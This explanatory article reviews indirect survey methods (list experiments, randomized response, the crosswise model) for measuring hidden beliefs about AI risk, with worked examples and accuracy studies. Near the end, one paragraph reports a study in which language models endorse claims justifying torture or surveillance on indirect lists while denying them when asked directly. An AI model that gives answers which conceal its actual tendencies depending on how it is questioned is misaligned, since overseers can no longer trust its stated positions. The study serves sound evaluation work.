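# Indirect survey methods for detecting concealed beliefs about AI risk

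## Why might a direct question miss what people believe about AI risk?

Researchers use indirect survey methods to ask about things people may not want to admit. The idea goes back to at least 1950, and social scientists have since used such methods to study subjects such as drug use, tax evasion, vote buying and racial prejudice. Researchers could also use them to find out whether people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) hold beliefs about its dangers that they will not state when asked directly. These dangers range from criminal misuse of AI to a loss of human control over advanced systems, and experts disagree widely about how likely the worst of them are.

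Four methods might detect beliefs that a direct question misses. In a list experiment, respondents say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which, and a random half see a list with the sensitive item added. In randomized response, a chance event that only the respondent sees, such as a coin flip, determines how they answer, so no single reply reveals the truth. The Bayesian truth serum is a scoring rule that rewards answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. The last method compares people's anonymous answers with those they give under their own names.

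No published study appears to have used the first three methods to measure what AI company staff, academic researchers or government officials believe about AI risk. *Hidden Topics* (2026) comes closest, but it applies list experiments to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than to people. Any claim about what these methods would show in the three groups is therefore inferred from research on other topics.

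### What counts as a concealed belief

A direct question is an ordinary survey question whose answer shows the respondent's stated position. A person conceals a belief when they knowingly hold it but give a different answer because of how somebody might react.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, supply a notation for this. Each respondent *i* has a true value D\*ᵢ, which is 1 if the person holds the belief and 0 if not, and a reported value Dᵢ, which is the answer to the direct question. If the person gives no answer, Dᵢ is missing (NA). Averaging over the population gives three quantities:

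- the true prevalence, π\* = E[D\*ᵢ], which is the share of people who hold the belief;
- the reported prevalence, π = E[Dᵢ | Dᵢ ≠ NA], which is the share of those answering who say they hold it;
- the sensitivity bias, δ = π − π\*, where the sensitivity of the question causes the difference.

A negative δ means under-reporting and a positive δ means over-reporting. If 40% of a company's staff think AI could well cause a catastrophe, and a quarter of them deny it, π is 30% and δ is −10 percentage points. When the only false answers are denials, the size of δ is π\* multiplied by the share of believers who deny the belief. When the only false answers are claims to hold the belief, the size of δ is (1 − π\*) multiplied by the share of non-believers who make that claim.

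Self-deception is one of several other things that can look like concealment in survey data. An engineer may be unable to admit, even privately, that her work frightens her. Blair and colleagues count this as a source of sensitivity bias, because she may want to avoid her own disapproval. But self-deception is a different problem from concealment and a harder one, because a method that hides her answer from everyone else does not hide it from her.

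Another reason is that people may have no settled view. The notation assumes that each respondent has exactly one true value, but Blair and colleagues say this fails where people hold no specific attitude, even if they would still answer the question. This is a serious worry for AI risk, because someone asked for a probability of human extinction may make up a number and would perhaps make up a different one next week. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts on their familiarity with safety research and how exposure to different safety arguments shifted their views. An expert whose view moves after reading an argument has changed her mind, or perhaps formed a view for the first time, so an indirect question would not have uncovered a hidden belief.

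On some topics, people also skip the question because giving any answer is sensitive. Since π counts only those who answer, nonresponse can change it a lot. Suppose 40 of 100 people hold the alarming belief, 20 of those 40 skip the question, and everyone else answers truthfully. Then 20 of the 80 answers are "yes", so π is 25% and δ is −15 points, although nobody lied. An analyst who sees only the 25% cannot distinguish this case from one in which everybody answered and 15 people falsely denied the belief.

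Answers can also be wrong because respondents misread the question or forget the facts. A respondent who takes "catastrophe" to mean a stock market crash will give a sincere but misleading answer.

### Four conditions for a false answer

Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias arises for a given respondent if and only if four things hold:

1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person or body whose reaction matters to them.
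2. The respondent thinks the referent can work out the answer, at least roughly.
3. The respondent thinks the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers no answer.
4. The respondent thinks that failing to give the preferred answer would bring a cost, to themselves or to others. It may be embarrassment, money or something worse.

All four are about what the respondent perceives. A watertight guarantee of confidentiality does nothing for a person who disbelieves it.

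Three invented cases show how the conditions apply. The first is an engineer at an AI company who thinks her employer's next model is dangerous. A survey firm promises her anonymity and then asks for her team, job title and years of service. All four conditions hold, because she has her employer in mind, suspects that management could identify her, assumes that management would like a reassuring answer, and fears for her job. Her suspicion would be reasonable. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of misreporting in surveys, cites a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population.

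Another example is a professor who believes the danger from AI is high but whose colleagues consider such talk unscientific. If he fills in an online form and the organisers publish only totals, he may well conclude that his colleagues will never learn what he wrote. The second condition then fails, and the theory predicts an honest answer. If a fellow researcher interviews him by telephone instead, the condition holds.

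The third case is a civil servant whose minister has publicly called AI an economic opportunity. She may think her superiors would prefer her to say nothing to survey researchers at all. The third condition allows for this silence, which may not count as concealment and would appear in the data as a missing answer.

The person in each of these cases hides alarm, but the same conditions could easily lead someone to hide doubt about AI risk instead. Suppose the engineer moves to a team that works on preventing AI catastrophes, where her colleagues took the job because the prospect frightens them, and she has come to think the danger is exaggerated. The referent is now her team, the preferred answer is concern, and dissent would hurt her standing among people she sees every day, so she has a reason to overstate her worry. She might even face both pressures at once, and her answer would then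 depend on whether she pictures her manager or her teammates reading it.

Tax evasion is a simpler case, because nearly everyone knows which answer is embarrassing. Blair and colleagues allow for different referents preferring different answers, and they note that some people hide racist views while others flaunt them. Such differences seem typical for AI risk. A population δ near zero is then compatible with a good deal of concealment, because biases in opposite directions offset each other. A sensible first step, suggested by Blair and colleagues, is to ask respondents, in surveys or focus groups, what they believe the relevant people want to hear.

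### How far people misreport when records exist

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often people with a reason to misreport do so. The best evidence comes from topics where researchers can check the truth. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that compare each respondent's answer with a record or measurement of what that person did. They distinguish three motives for misreporting: people may fear material consequences, care how others see them, or care how they see themselves.

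In these studies, a false negative is a person who has the trait but is counted as lacking it, and a false positive is the reverse. *Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) matched survey answers from businesses in Kampala, Uganda, to the records of two tax authorities. The project eventually covered 3,383 firms. In the results that Bursztyn and colleagues report, 43% of firms had evaded tax, but only 9% said so when asked directly. The false-negative rate was 85%. Out of every 100 firms, about six of the 43 evaders admitted it, and about three of the 57 compliant firms reported evasion that had not happened. Roughly a third of the firms that reported evasion had therefore not evaded tax.

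The table shows this and some other cases from the same review. The denial rate for convicts is 100% minus the share who admitted a conviction.

| Subject of the direct question | True share | Share reporting it | Share of those concerned who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in an online dice-prediction game | 24% | 2% | 90% |
| Tax evasion by firms in Uganda | 43% | 9% | 85% |
| Prior conviction, among people who had one | 100% | 58% | 42% |
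| Smoking, among female soldiers | 26% | 19% | 33% |
| Not voting, Norwegian elections 1969–2021 | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 15% | 13% | 18% |

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, asked online workers to predict a die roll in their heads and paid $2 to anyone who then reported a correct prediction. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but the researchers could estimate how many people had cheated because honest players win one time in six. Even with such low stakes, an estimated nine in ten cheats later denied cheating in an anonymous survey. Some may have worried about their payment, and others may not have wanted to think of themselves as cheats.

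People seem to misreport their political attitudes much less than their taxes. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments across 30 years of research and found biases that were typically under 10 percentage points, with almost none for prejudice and larger ones for support for authoritarian regimes. These results don't establish that people tell the truth about their opinions in general.

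That conclusion is premature, for two reasons. First, the figures are in different units. The 85% is a share of tax evaders, whereas a bias of 10 points is a share of everyone surveyed. Expressed as δ, the Ugandan result is still very large at −34 points, but the Norwegian one is only −3 points, even though a quarter of non-voters claimed to have voted. If 10% of researchers held some unpopular view about AI and half of them denied it, δ would be −5 points, which a reader of the survey would call small. Second, nobody had records of the attitudes to check the answers against. Blair and colleagues say that theirs "is not a validation study", and their estimates are only as good as the list experiments behind them.

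Beliefs about AI risk probably lie somewhere between these cases. Holding such a belief is not a crime, which is a reason to expect less denial than in Uganda. But the biases are larger when the people whose reaction respondents fear can punish them, and an employer can dismiss people, though not imprison them. This is a guess from analogy, and nobody has measured it.

### Why beliefs are hard to check

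If direct questions may mislead, one wants to know whether an indirect method does better. Höglinger and Jann distinguish three ways of finding out.

The most common way to test an indirect method is comparative validation, in which researchers ask some respondents the direct question, use the indirect method on others, and compare the totals. To conclude from this comparison that the indirect method is better, they need the more-is-better assumption, which holds that whichever method yields a higher figure for an undesirable trait is more accurate, because people under-report such traits. But the figure can also be higher because indirect methods have unusual instructions, and respondents who misunderstand them can be counted as having the trait when they don't. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, describe this problem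 as counting "innocent" respondents as "guilty" ones.

An aggregate-level validation compares the method's estimate with a known total, such as official turnout. This removes the need for the assumption, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, 20 people in a group of 100 might have the trait. If ten of them deny it and ten of the other 80 misread the instructions and are counted as having it, the estimate is 20%, which is correct even though the method has misclassified 20 people. The two errors would no longer balance in a group where fewer people had a reason to lie or more people misread the instructions.

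Only an individual-level validation, which uses records for each person, separates the two kinds of error. With most indirect methods, a single answer reveals nothing on its own, so researchers split the sample according to the records and apply the method to each part. The estimated rate of tax evasion should be 100% among known evaders and zero among firms known to comply. Markhof and colleagues did this in Uganda and found that four methods gave very different totals but differed little in accuracy. Under the more-is-better assumption, the method with the highest total would have looked clearly best. Such studies are rare. Höglinger and Jann cite a review of 35 years of work on randomized response that found six, and they knew of five more.

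Researchers can check some survey answers against tax or electoral records, but no record shows who privately expects an AI catastrophe. Bursztyn and colleagues list racial and xenophobic attitudes among the subjects without individual benchmarks, and beliefs about AI risk lack them too. Private messages or resignations might offer hints, though people resign for many reasons. Even the total number of people who hold a belief is hard to establish. A secret ballot provided that total for voters' views on an abortion measure, but AI researchers have never held one on whether their field is dangerous.

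The remaining way to test indirect methods is to compare their results with answers to direct questions, which requires knowing in advance which answer people hide. If some respondents hide alarm and others hide doubt, a higher estimate of alarm is more accurate for the first group but less accurate for the second, so a higher total does not show that either group has become more honest. Evidence of the methods' accuracy has to come from subjects with records, such as taxes, votes and dice rolls.

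## How does a list experiment work, and how accurate has it been?

The list experiment, also called the item count technique, is by far the indirect method political scientists use most. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced it in her 1984 dissertation. Respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, so an interviewer, an employer or a later reader of the data usually cannot tell which ones they counted. This removes one of the four conditions for a false answer, the respondent's belief that somebody can work out what she said.

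### A worked example from Kenya

Eric Kramon surveyed 1,927 Kenyans after the elections of 2007 to find out how common vote buying was, and Blair and colleagues use his survey to explain the method. Interviewers read out a list of things that might have happened to people during the campaign and asked how many had happened to them. The control group heard four items:

- politicians put up posters or signs in your area;
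- you read the newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign;
- you met a politician personally to discuss his or her candidacy;
- you discussed the campaign with a chief or another traditional leader.

Another randomly chosen group heard the same four items plus a fifth about having received money from a party or politician. The remaining respondents heard the four items plus a more embarrassing fifth, about having voted for a party or politician because of the money. The means below come from the answers of 1,844 people reported by Blair and colleagues.

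| List heard | 1 item | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items | People | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control items only | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 622 | 1.73 |
| With "received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 653 | 1.93 |
| With "voted because of money" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 569 | 1.96 |

People were randomly assigned to hear one of the lists, so the four control items should add about the same amount to each group's mean. Any remaining difference between the means comes from the fifth item. The estimated share of people who received money is the difference between the first two means, which is 20.4% before rounding. The same method gives an estimate of 23.5% for people who voted a certain way because of money.

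These two figures cannot both be right, since anyone who sold their vote must also have received the money. Sampling error easily explains the contradiction, because each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The 95% intervals run from roughly 11% to 30% and from 13% to 34%.

Kramon also asked direct questions. The direct and list estimates were similar for receiving money, but the list estimate was clearly higher for voting because of money. Perhaps people will admit that a politician gave them cash but not that it influenced their vote.

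### The two assumptions

Let Yᵢ(0) be the number of control items that respondent *i* reports on the short list, and Yᵢ(1) the total that the same person would report on the long one. As before, D\*ᵢ is 1 if the person has the sensitive trait and 0 if not. The method works if Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) + D\*ᵢ, because the difference between the group means then has an expected value of E[D\*ᵢ], which is the true prevalence π\*. Two assumptions guarantee this:

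- **No design effect:** adding the sensitive item does not change how many control items people report.
- **No liars:** people who see the sensitive item count it truthfully.

A design effect could arise if a respondent finds the fifth item so offensive that she reports a lower total to distance herself from it, or if an alarming item changes how she judges the harmless ones.

The "no liars" assumption is most at risk when an honest total would reveal the respondent's answer to the sensitive item. If all four control items apply to a Kenyan voter who also took money, his honest answer is five, and the interviewer would know he took it. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Twelve people in the "received money" group answered five. In the control group, 4% reported all four items, so all four probably applied to about 26 people in the "received money" group. The other 14 or so may have taken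 no money, or may have taken it and answered "four".

A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. If no control item applies to an engineer who privately expects an AI catastrophe, her honest answer is "one", and anyone who knows her well could work out which item she counted. A total of zero always reveals that the respondent does not hold the belief, which is mainly a problem when people want to hide doubt rather than alarm.

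Researchers can test for some design effects. Adding an item should raise a person's total by one or leave it unchanged, so low totals should not be more common in the group with the longer list. In Kenya, 47% of the control group reported just one item, compared with 36% of the "received money" group, which fits this pattern. Blair and colleagues had enough information to run a formal version of this test on 166 list experiments, and 160 passed. They warn that researchers may not have published or shared experiments that failed.

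### What the method costs in precision

Hiding individual answers makes the estimate much noisier. When half the sample sees each list, Blair and colleagues give the variance of the list estimate as

V = [π\*(1 − π\*) + 4·V(Y(0)) + 4·cov(Y(0), D\*)] / (N − 1),

where N is the number of respondents, V(Y(0)) is the variance of the control count, and the last term is the covariance between that count and the sensitive trait. The variance for a direct question is only π(1 − π)/(N − 1), where π is the share who report the trait.

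Their example has 2,000 respondents, a true prevalence of 50% and a direct question that overstates it by 10 points. In past studies the control count had an average variance of 0.75 and an average covariance of 0.025 with the trait. The bracket for the list experiment is then 0.25 + 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.35, against 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for the direct question. The standard errors are 4.09 and 1.10 percentage points. The list estimate has about 14 times the variance, so it would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

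Nearly 90% of that variance comes from the control items, which are of no interest in themselves. Half the sample also never sees the sensitive item.

Whether the list experiment's extra noise is worth accepting depends on how biased the direct question is. A common way to compare the two methods is by root mean square error, the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance. With 1,000 respondents, the list estimate has a standard error of about 5.8 points, so a direct question can be several points off and still be closer to the truth on average. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that the list experiment is the better choice when the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents or 3.9 points with 2,000.

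Showing that people are concealing something requires a much larger bias, because the researcher must show that the list and direct estimates differ. With 1,000 respondents, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if it exceeds 16 percentage points. Comparing groups is harder still. A list experiment with 2,000 respondents has an 80% chance of showing that a belief is more common in one group than another only if the two shares differ by more than 20 points.

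Several variants reduce the noise, including the double list experiment, which Miller also proposed. Everyone answers two lists with different control items. Half the respondents see the sensitive item on the first list and half see it on the second, so each person is in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other. Averaging the two estimates roughly halves the variance. In the example above, the standard error would fall from 4.09 to about 2.9 points.

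A better choice of control items can cut the variance by 40% to 55%. Miller advised researchers to mix common items with rare ones and to pick items that seldom apply to the same person, so that most totals fall near the middle. This also reduces floor and ceiling effects. But the totals must still vary enough to protect respondents, even though that variation makes the estimate less precise. If every respondent's control total were exactly two, a total of three would reveal the sensitive answer.

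In another variant, researchers first ask directly and then use the list only for people who do not admit to the trait. This has reduced the variance by 12% to 50%, and by 88% in a study of an anti-abortion ballot measure where the researchers knew the actual vote totals. The method works only if nobody claims the trait falsely. That assumption is reasonable for drug use but doubtful for AI risk, where some people may overstate their worry.

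### What 264 list experiments found

To find out how much people misreport, Blair and colleagues looked for every list experiment up to the end of 2017, published or not, and found 487. For 264 of these, from 92 papers, they had a direct estimate, a list estimate and a prediction about which way people would misreport. They subtracted the list estimate from the direct one, so a positive figure means that more people claimed the trait when asked directly than the list estimate implied. The table gives most of the results by topic.

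| Topic | Expected misreporting | Direct minus list, in points (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Over-reporting | +14 (+7 to +21) | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Under-reporting | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Vote buying | Under-reporting | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Voting in elections | Over-reporting | +7 (−1 to +14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Under-reporting | +4 (−2 to +9) | 9 |
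| Religious prejudice | Under-reporting | −1 (−7 to +4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Under-reporting | −1 (−8 to +6) | 16 |

The errata give figures of +14.2 points for authoritarian support and −8.4 points for vote buying. They also correct a sign error in the article's text on sexual orientation. None of the eleven corrections changes a conclusion.

Results vary widely around these averages. Blair and colleagues estimate that over-reporting of support for an authoritarian regime lies between 4.5 and 23.9 points in half of all settings. Estimates from individual studies of vote buying range from −24 to +5 points.

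The results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who offer two explanations. People may hold the views they report, or the list may not have given them enough cover to admit to worse ones. The method is also too noisy to detect moderate biases, and Blair and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the data rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on the direct question and to demonstrate a bias of typical size.

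All these gaps measure concealment only if the list estimates are right.

### A check against turnout records

Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, checked list estimates against individual records. They studied non-voting because many non-voters claim to have voted and officials record who did. Two surveys, both taken after general elections in 2017, covered 3,455 people in New Zealand and 3,189 in London. Researchers then used the marked electoral rolls to establish whether each respondent had voted, and succeeded for 3,451 of the New Zealanders and 2,595 of the Londoners.

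The lists followed standard advice. The New Zealand control items, for example, included discussing the election with family or friends, which most people do, and working for a party campaign, which few do. Both experiments passed the usual tests for design effects, and the lists looked more accurate than direct questions on the usual comparisons. In New Zealand, the direct question understated the official non-voting rate by 15.8 percentage points and the list experiment by 10.2. The London figures were 16.3 and 10.7. A researcher who had only these totals would have concluded that the list had persuaded some non-voters to be honest.

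Kuhn and Vivyan found otherwise when they used the individual records. They calculated the list estimate separately for voters and non-voters, which gave them the rate of each kind of error.

| | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand: non-voters counted as voters | 29% | 39% |
| New Zealand: voters counted as non-voters | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| London: non-voters counted as voters | 27% | 43% |
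| London: voters counted as non-voters | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The list estimates were higher because the method had misclassified some voters. Such errors can be hard to see in a total because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In London, the records covered 2,218 voters and 336 non-voters. At the method's error rates, about 175 voters would be wrongly counted as non-voters and 144 non-voters as voters. The list therefore puts non-voting in the sample at 14.4%, when the true figure was 13.2%.

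The surveys included few non-voters, so the list may have been somewhat better or much worse than the direct question at getting them to tell the truth. The rise in false positives is statistically significant in New Zealand but falls just short in London. Overall, the share of people classified correctly was lower with the list than with the direct question, by 7 percentage points in New Zealand and 8 in London, and both differences are statistically significant.

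Kuhn and Vivyan do not conclude that direct questions are always better. Non-voters were a small part of both samples, and only about three in ten of them lied when asked directly, so the list could prevent little lying. A list experiment is more useful when a trait is common or when most people who have it deny it.

### Why careless answers distort the estimate

A list question takes more effort than a direct one because respondents must consider each item, keep count and report a total, and some skip part of the work. Two questions after the list, Kuhn and Vivyan tested the Londoners' memory of it, and 39% could name neither the first item nor the last. About 12% failed this test and had also answered the list question unusually fast. Kuhn and Vivyan classed these respondents as probably careless, and the list experiment was clearly less accurate for them than for everyone else.

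Suppose a careless respondent picks a total at random. On a list of four items the possible answers run from zero to four and average 2. On a list of five they run from zero to five and average 2.5. The difference is 0.5, whatever the fifth item says, so a group of people who all answered at random would appear to have a prevalence of 50%. If a share λ of respondents answer this way and the rest answer correctly, the expected estimate is

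(1 − λ)·π\* + λ·0.5,

provided that careless people are as likely as others to have the trait. Kuhn and Vivyan estimate from their false positives that λ was about 14% in both surveys, if careless people did answer at random. At that rate a belief held by 10% of people would appear to be held by 15.6%, and one held by 80% would appear to be held by 75.8%. The distortion is worst for rare beliefs, where it looks exactly like the discovery of something hidden.

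The same reasoning gives a rough rule for choosing between the two methods. Even under the optimistic assumption that the list experiment removes all lying, random answering would still misclassify λ/2 of the sample. A direct question misclassifies people who have the trait but deny it, and their share of the sample is the size of the sensitivity bias δ. With λ at 14%, the list makes fewer errors only if δ is larger than 7 points. A bigger survey would not lower this threshold.

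Other kinds of carelessness may also bias the estimate. People who always pick the highest number available would answer one higher on the longer list, which pulls the estimate towards 100%, while people who say "two" to every list pull it towards zero because their answer is the same for both lists. Researchers rarely know which habit has the larger effect.

Researchers can check a list experiment for error by adding a placebo item, a statement that applies to almost nobody. Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, used one in a face-to-face survey in Singapore. A control group of 757 people saw four neutral statements, and another 492 people saw the same four plus a statement that the prime minister had invited them to dinner at his official residence the following week. The mean number of statements that respondents said applied to them should not have changed,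 but it rose from 1.72 to 1.85, which would imply that 13% had been invited. For random answering alone to explain the rise, about a quarter of respondents would have had to answer that way.

Nearly all the inflation came from people with less education. Among those with primary schooling or none, the mean rose from 1.49 to 2.08, a larger increase than if all of them had answered at random, though only 48 of them saw the longer list. Among people with a college education, the mean stayed at 1.74. The published article, *Placebo statements in list experiments* (Riambau and Ostwald, 2020), also reports inflation only among respondents with little education. It appears to use a separate survey, since *Supplementary Material for “Placebo Statements in List Experiments”* (2020) dates the fieldwork to March and April 2019, two years after the survey in the working paper.

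This is mildly encouraging for surveys of AI researchers, most of whom have degrees. But Kuhn and Vivyan found false positives in relatively well-educated populations, and even well-qualified engineers may rush through a questionnaire when they are busy.

Riambau and Ostwald recommend giving the control group a placebo item so that both lists have the same length. Random answers then have the same average in both groups and add zero to the difference instead of 0.5. With λ at 14%, a belief held by 10% of people would appear to be held by 8.6% rather than 15.6%. The placebo item makes the estimate less accurate for very common beliefs, and the estimate for a belief held by 80% would fall to 68.8%.

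### The popularity of Vladimir Putin

Longer lists can also lower estimates. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) used list experiments to test whether Russians exaggerate their support for the president to pollsters. Each survey had about 1,600 respondents. The control group said how many of three politicians they supported, and the treatment group saw the same three plus Putin.

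In January 2015 the control group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the treatment group 1.92. The difference put Putin's support at 81%, close to the 86% who said they supported him when asked directly, and the researchers concluded that his popularity was largely genuine. In their 2020 and 2021 surveys, the list estimates were 9 to 23 percentage points below the direct ones. An obvious explanation was that Russians had become more afraid to criticise him.

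But the researchers had also run the experiment with the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the Communist presidential candidate Pavel Grudinin, all of whom Russians could safely support or reject.

| Person and date | Support, direct question | Support, list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% (two lists) |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
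| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

It is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians were pretending to like Fidel Castro. Frye and colleagues attribute the gaps to artificial deflation, in which respondents tend to undercount more as the list gets longer. Random answering cannot be the cause, because it would have raised Grudinin's 30% towards 50%, but his figure fell to 18%. When they replaced the politicians on the control list with ordinary statements, such as one about being satisfied with one's income, the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

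The results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny are harder to interpret. In three experiments in early 2021, list estimates of his support were between 15% and 23%, close to the 20% to 22% who supported him openly. Deflation may not have affected these estimates, or it may have cancelled out hidden support from people who were afraid to name a man the state had just arrested.

One possible correction is to subtract the placebo gap from the real one. For June 2022 this leaves 21 − 14 = 7 points of possible pretence about Putin, but the sampling error is larger than that, and the subtraction is valid only if deflation is equal for both men. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but say they cannot rule out some exaggeration. They say that without the placebos they might have made strong and quite possibly wrong claims.

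Their results also cast doubt on the largest figure in the meta-analysis, the 14.2 points of apparent over-reporting of support for authoritarian regimes. Artificial deflation makes a list estimate too low, which looks the same as people overstating their support when asked directly, so some of the 14.2 points could come from the method. Inflation of the kind found in Singapore has the opposite effect and could account for some of the 8.4 points of apparent under-reporting of vote buying. Ostwald and Riambau pooled several placebo studies and found average inflation of 7 to 8 points, close to that figure. Nobody has shown that the artefacts explain either result, but the results of a list experiment on AI risk without a placebo item would be open to the same doubt.

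### List experiments on language models

*Hidden Topics*, a February 2026 paper by Maxim Chupilkin, applied the method to three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. Each model received two true and two false statements, such as that dolphins are mammals and that the Earth is flat, and had to return the number it agreed with. The treatment list added one of four claims, that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Chupilkin ran each version 100 times per model. The surveillance claim raised the average count for all three models. The other three claims raised it for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-5, and a placebo claim that the Sun rises in the west had no effect. Claude endorsed none of the claims when asked direct yes-or-no questions, while Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed only the surveillance claim. These results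 are not evidence about how people respond, because the 100 runs are repeated outputs of one system, and a model has no employer to fear and does not get bored during a questionnaire. The list would not protect a human respondent either, because anyone who knows basic science would agree with exactly two control statements, so a count of three would reveal agreement with the sensitive one.

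## How does randomized response work, and how accurate has it been?

Randomized response hides a person's answer behind a chance event, such as the roll of a die, whereas a list experiment hides it inside a total. Because the researcher knows the odds, they can estimate how many people have the trait. The method is about twenty years older than the list experiment and usually gives more precise estimates, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether people follow its strange instructions.

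### Warner's design

Stanley Warner introduced randomized response in 1965. His version uses a sensitive statement and its opposite, such as "I have done cocaine" and "I have never done cocaine" (Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch, 2021, *Nothing but the truth?*). The respondent rolls a die in private. If it shows one or two, she says whether the first statement is true. Otherwise, she says whether the second is true. A cocaine user who rolled a one and a non-user who rolled a five would both say "true", so the researcher cannot tell from the answer alone whether a respondent has used cocaine.

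Let p be the chance that the die picks the sensitive statement and π\* the true prevalence. If everyone follows the instructions, the share who say "true" is

y = p·π\* + (1 − p)(1 − π\*).

The first term covers people with the trait who got the sensitive statement, and the second covers people without it who got the opposite one. Solving for π\* gives the estimate:

π\* = (y + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

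With this die, p is 1/3, so if 60% of people say "true", the estimate is 20%. A fair coin would not work, because at p = 1/2 half of the respondents would say "true" whatever the prevalence, and the denominator would be zero.

### Forced answers

The forced-response design has only one question, and a chance event determines who must ignore it and give a fixed answer. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 engineers whether they think their employer's next model could cause a catastrophe. Each engineer privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one must say "yes", those who roll a six must say "no", and the rest answer truthfully.

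If p₁ is the chance of a forced "yes" and p₀ the chance of a forced "no", the expected share of "yes" answers is y = p₁ + (1 − p₁ − p₀)·π\*. Rearranging gives the estimate that Höglinger and Jann use:

π\* = (y − p₁) / (1 − p₁ − p₀).

The observed share y has the usual variance of a proportion, y(1 − y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of respondents. Dividing a quantity by a constant divides its variance by the square of that constant, so the variance of the estimate is

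V = y(1 − y) / [(n − 1)(1 − p₁ − p₀)²].

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 engineers answer "yes". About 167 of them rolled a one and had to say "yes". The other 133 come from the roughly 667 engineers who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 133/667, or 20%. Its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly, so the variance is about three times as large.

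The die protects the engineers only partly. By Bayes' rule, someone who says "yes" has a 56% chance of holding the belief (0.20 × 5/6 ÷ 0.30), and someone who says "no" has a 5% chance. An engineer who is not worried about the model but rolls a one must falsely say "yes". That answer may look disloyal, and anyone who saw it would have good reason to suspect her. She could say "no" instead, and nobody would know that she had broken the rules.

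If half of the unworried engineers who roll a one do this, about 67 "yes" answers disappear and the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. The estimate can even be negative when the belief is rare. At a true prevalence of 2%, the same behaviour would give an estimate of about −10%.

### Unrelated questions and the crosswise model

The unrelated-question design avoids forced answers by giving some people a harmless question instead. Höglinger and Jann told respondents to think of an acquaintance's house number. If its first digit was between one and five (about a 78% chance), they answered the sensitive question. Otherwise they answered a question about their mother's birthday, such as whether it fell in the first half of the year. If u is the chance of getting the harmless question and z is the share of people who would answer "yes" to it, then the overall share of "yes" answers is y = (1 − u)·π\*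 + u·z, and the estimate of π\* is (y − u·z)/(1 − u).

In the crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, every respondent considers two questions, one sensitive and one harmless, such as whether their mother was born between January and March. Respondents say only whether their two answers are the same or different. They need no coin or die, which makes the method convenient for online surveys.

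Two answers are the same if both are "yes" or both are "no". If p is now the share of people whose harmless answer is "yes", the share who say "same" is p·π\* + (1 − p)(1 − π\*). This is Warner's equation again, so the estimate has the same formula too. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, give the variance as

V = π\*(1 − π\*)/n + p(1 − p) / [n(2p − 1)²].

The variance formula comes from dividing y(1 − y)/n by (2p − 1)² and writing y in terms of π\*. The first term is the variance from a direct question answered honestly, and the second is the variance added by the randomization that protects privacy.

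Suppose 1,000 AI researchers answer a crosswise question that pairs a belief they might hide with whether their mother was born between January and March. If a quarter of the mothers were, p is 0.25. If 700 researchers say their two answers are the "same", the estimated share who hold the belief is (0.70 + 0.25 − 1)/(0.50 − 1), or 10%. The standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

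Researchers can make their estimates more precise by choosing a rarer or more common harmless trait, but respondents then have less privacy. The table shows this tradeoff for 1,000 people when 10% hold the belief.

| Share of people whose harmless answer is "yes" | Standard error, in points | Chance that a person who says "different" holds the belief | Chance that a person who says "same" holds it |
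|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 1.4 | 55% | 1% |
| 1 in 6 | 2.0 | 36% | 2% |
| 1 in 4 | 2.9 | 25% | 4% |
| 5 in 12 | 9.4 | 13% | 7% |

In the first row, a person who says "different" probably holds the belief, so the method gives her little protection. In the last row, her answer reveals very little, but the estimate is nearly useless. Surveys tend to use designs between these two.

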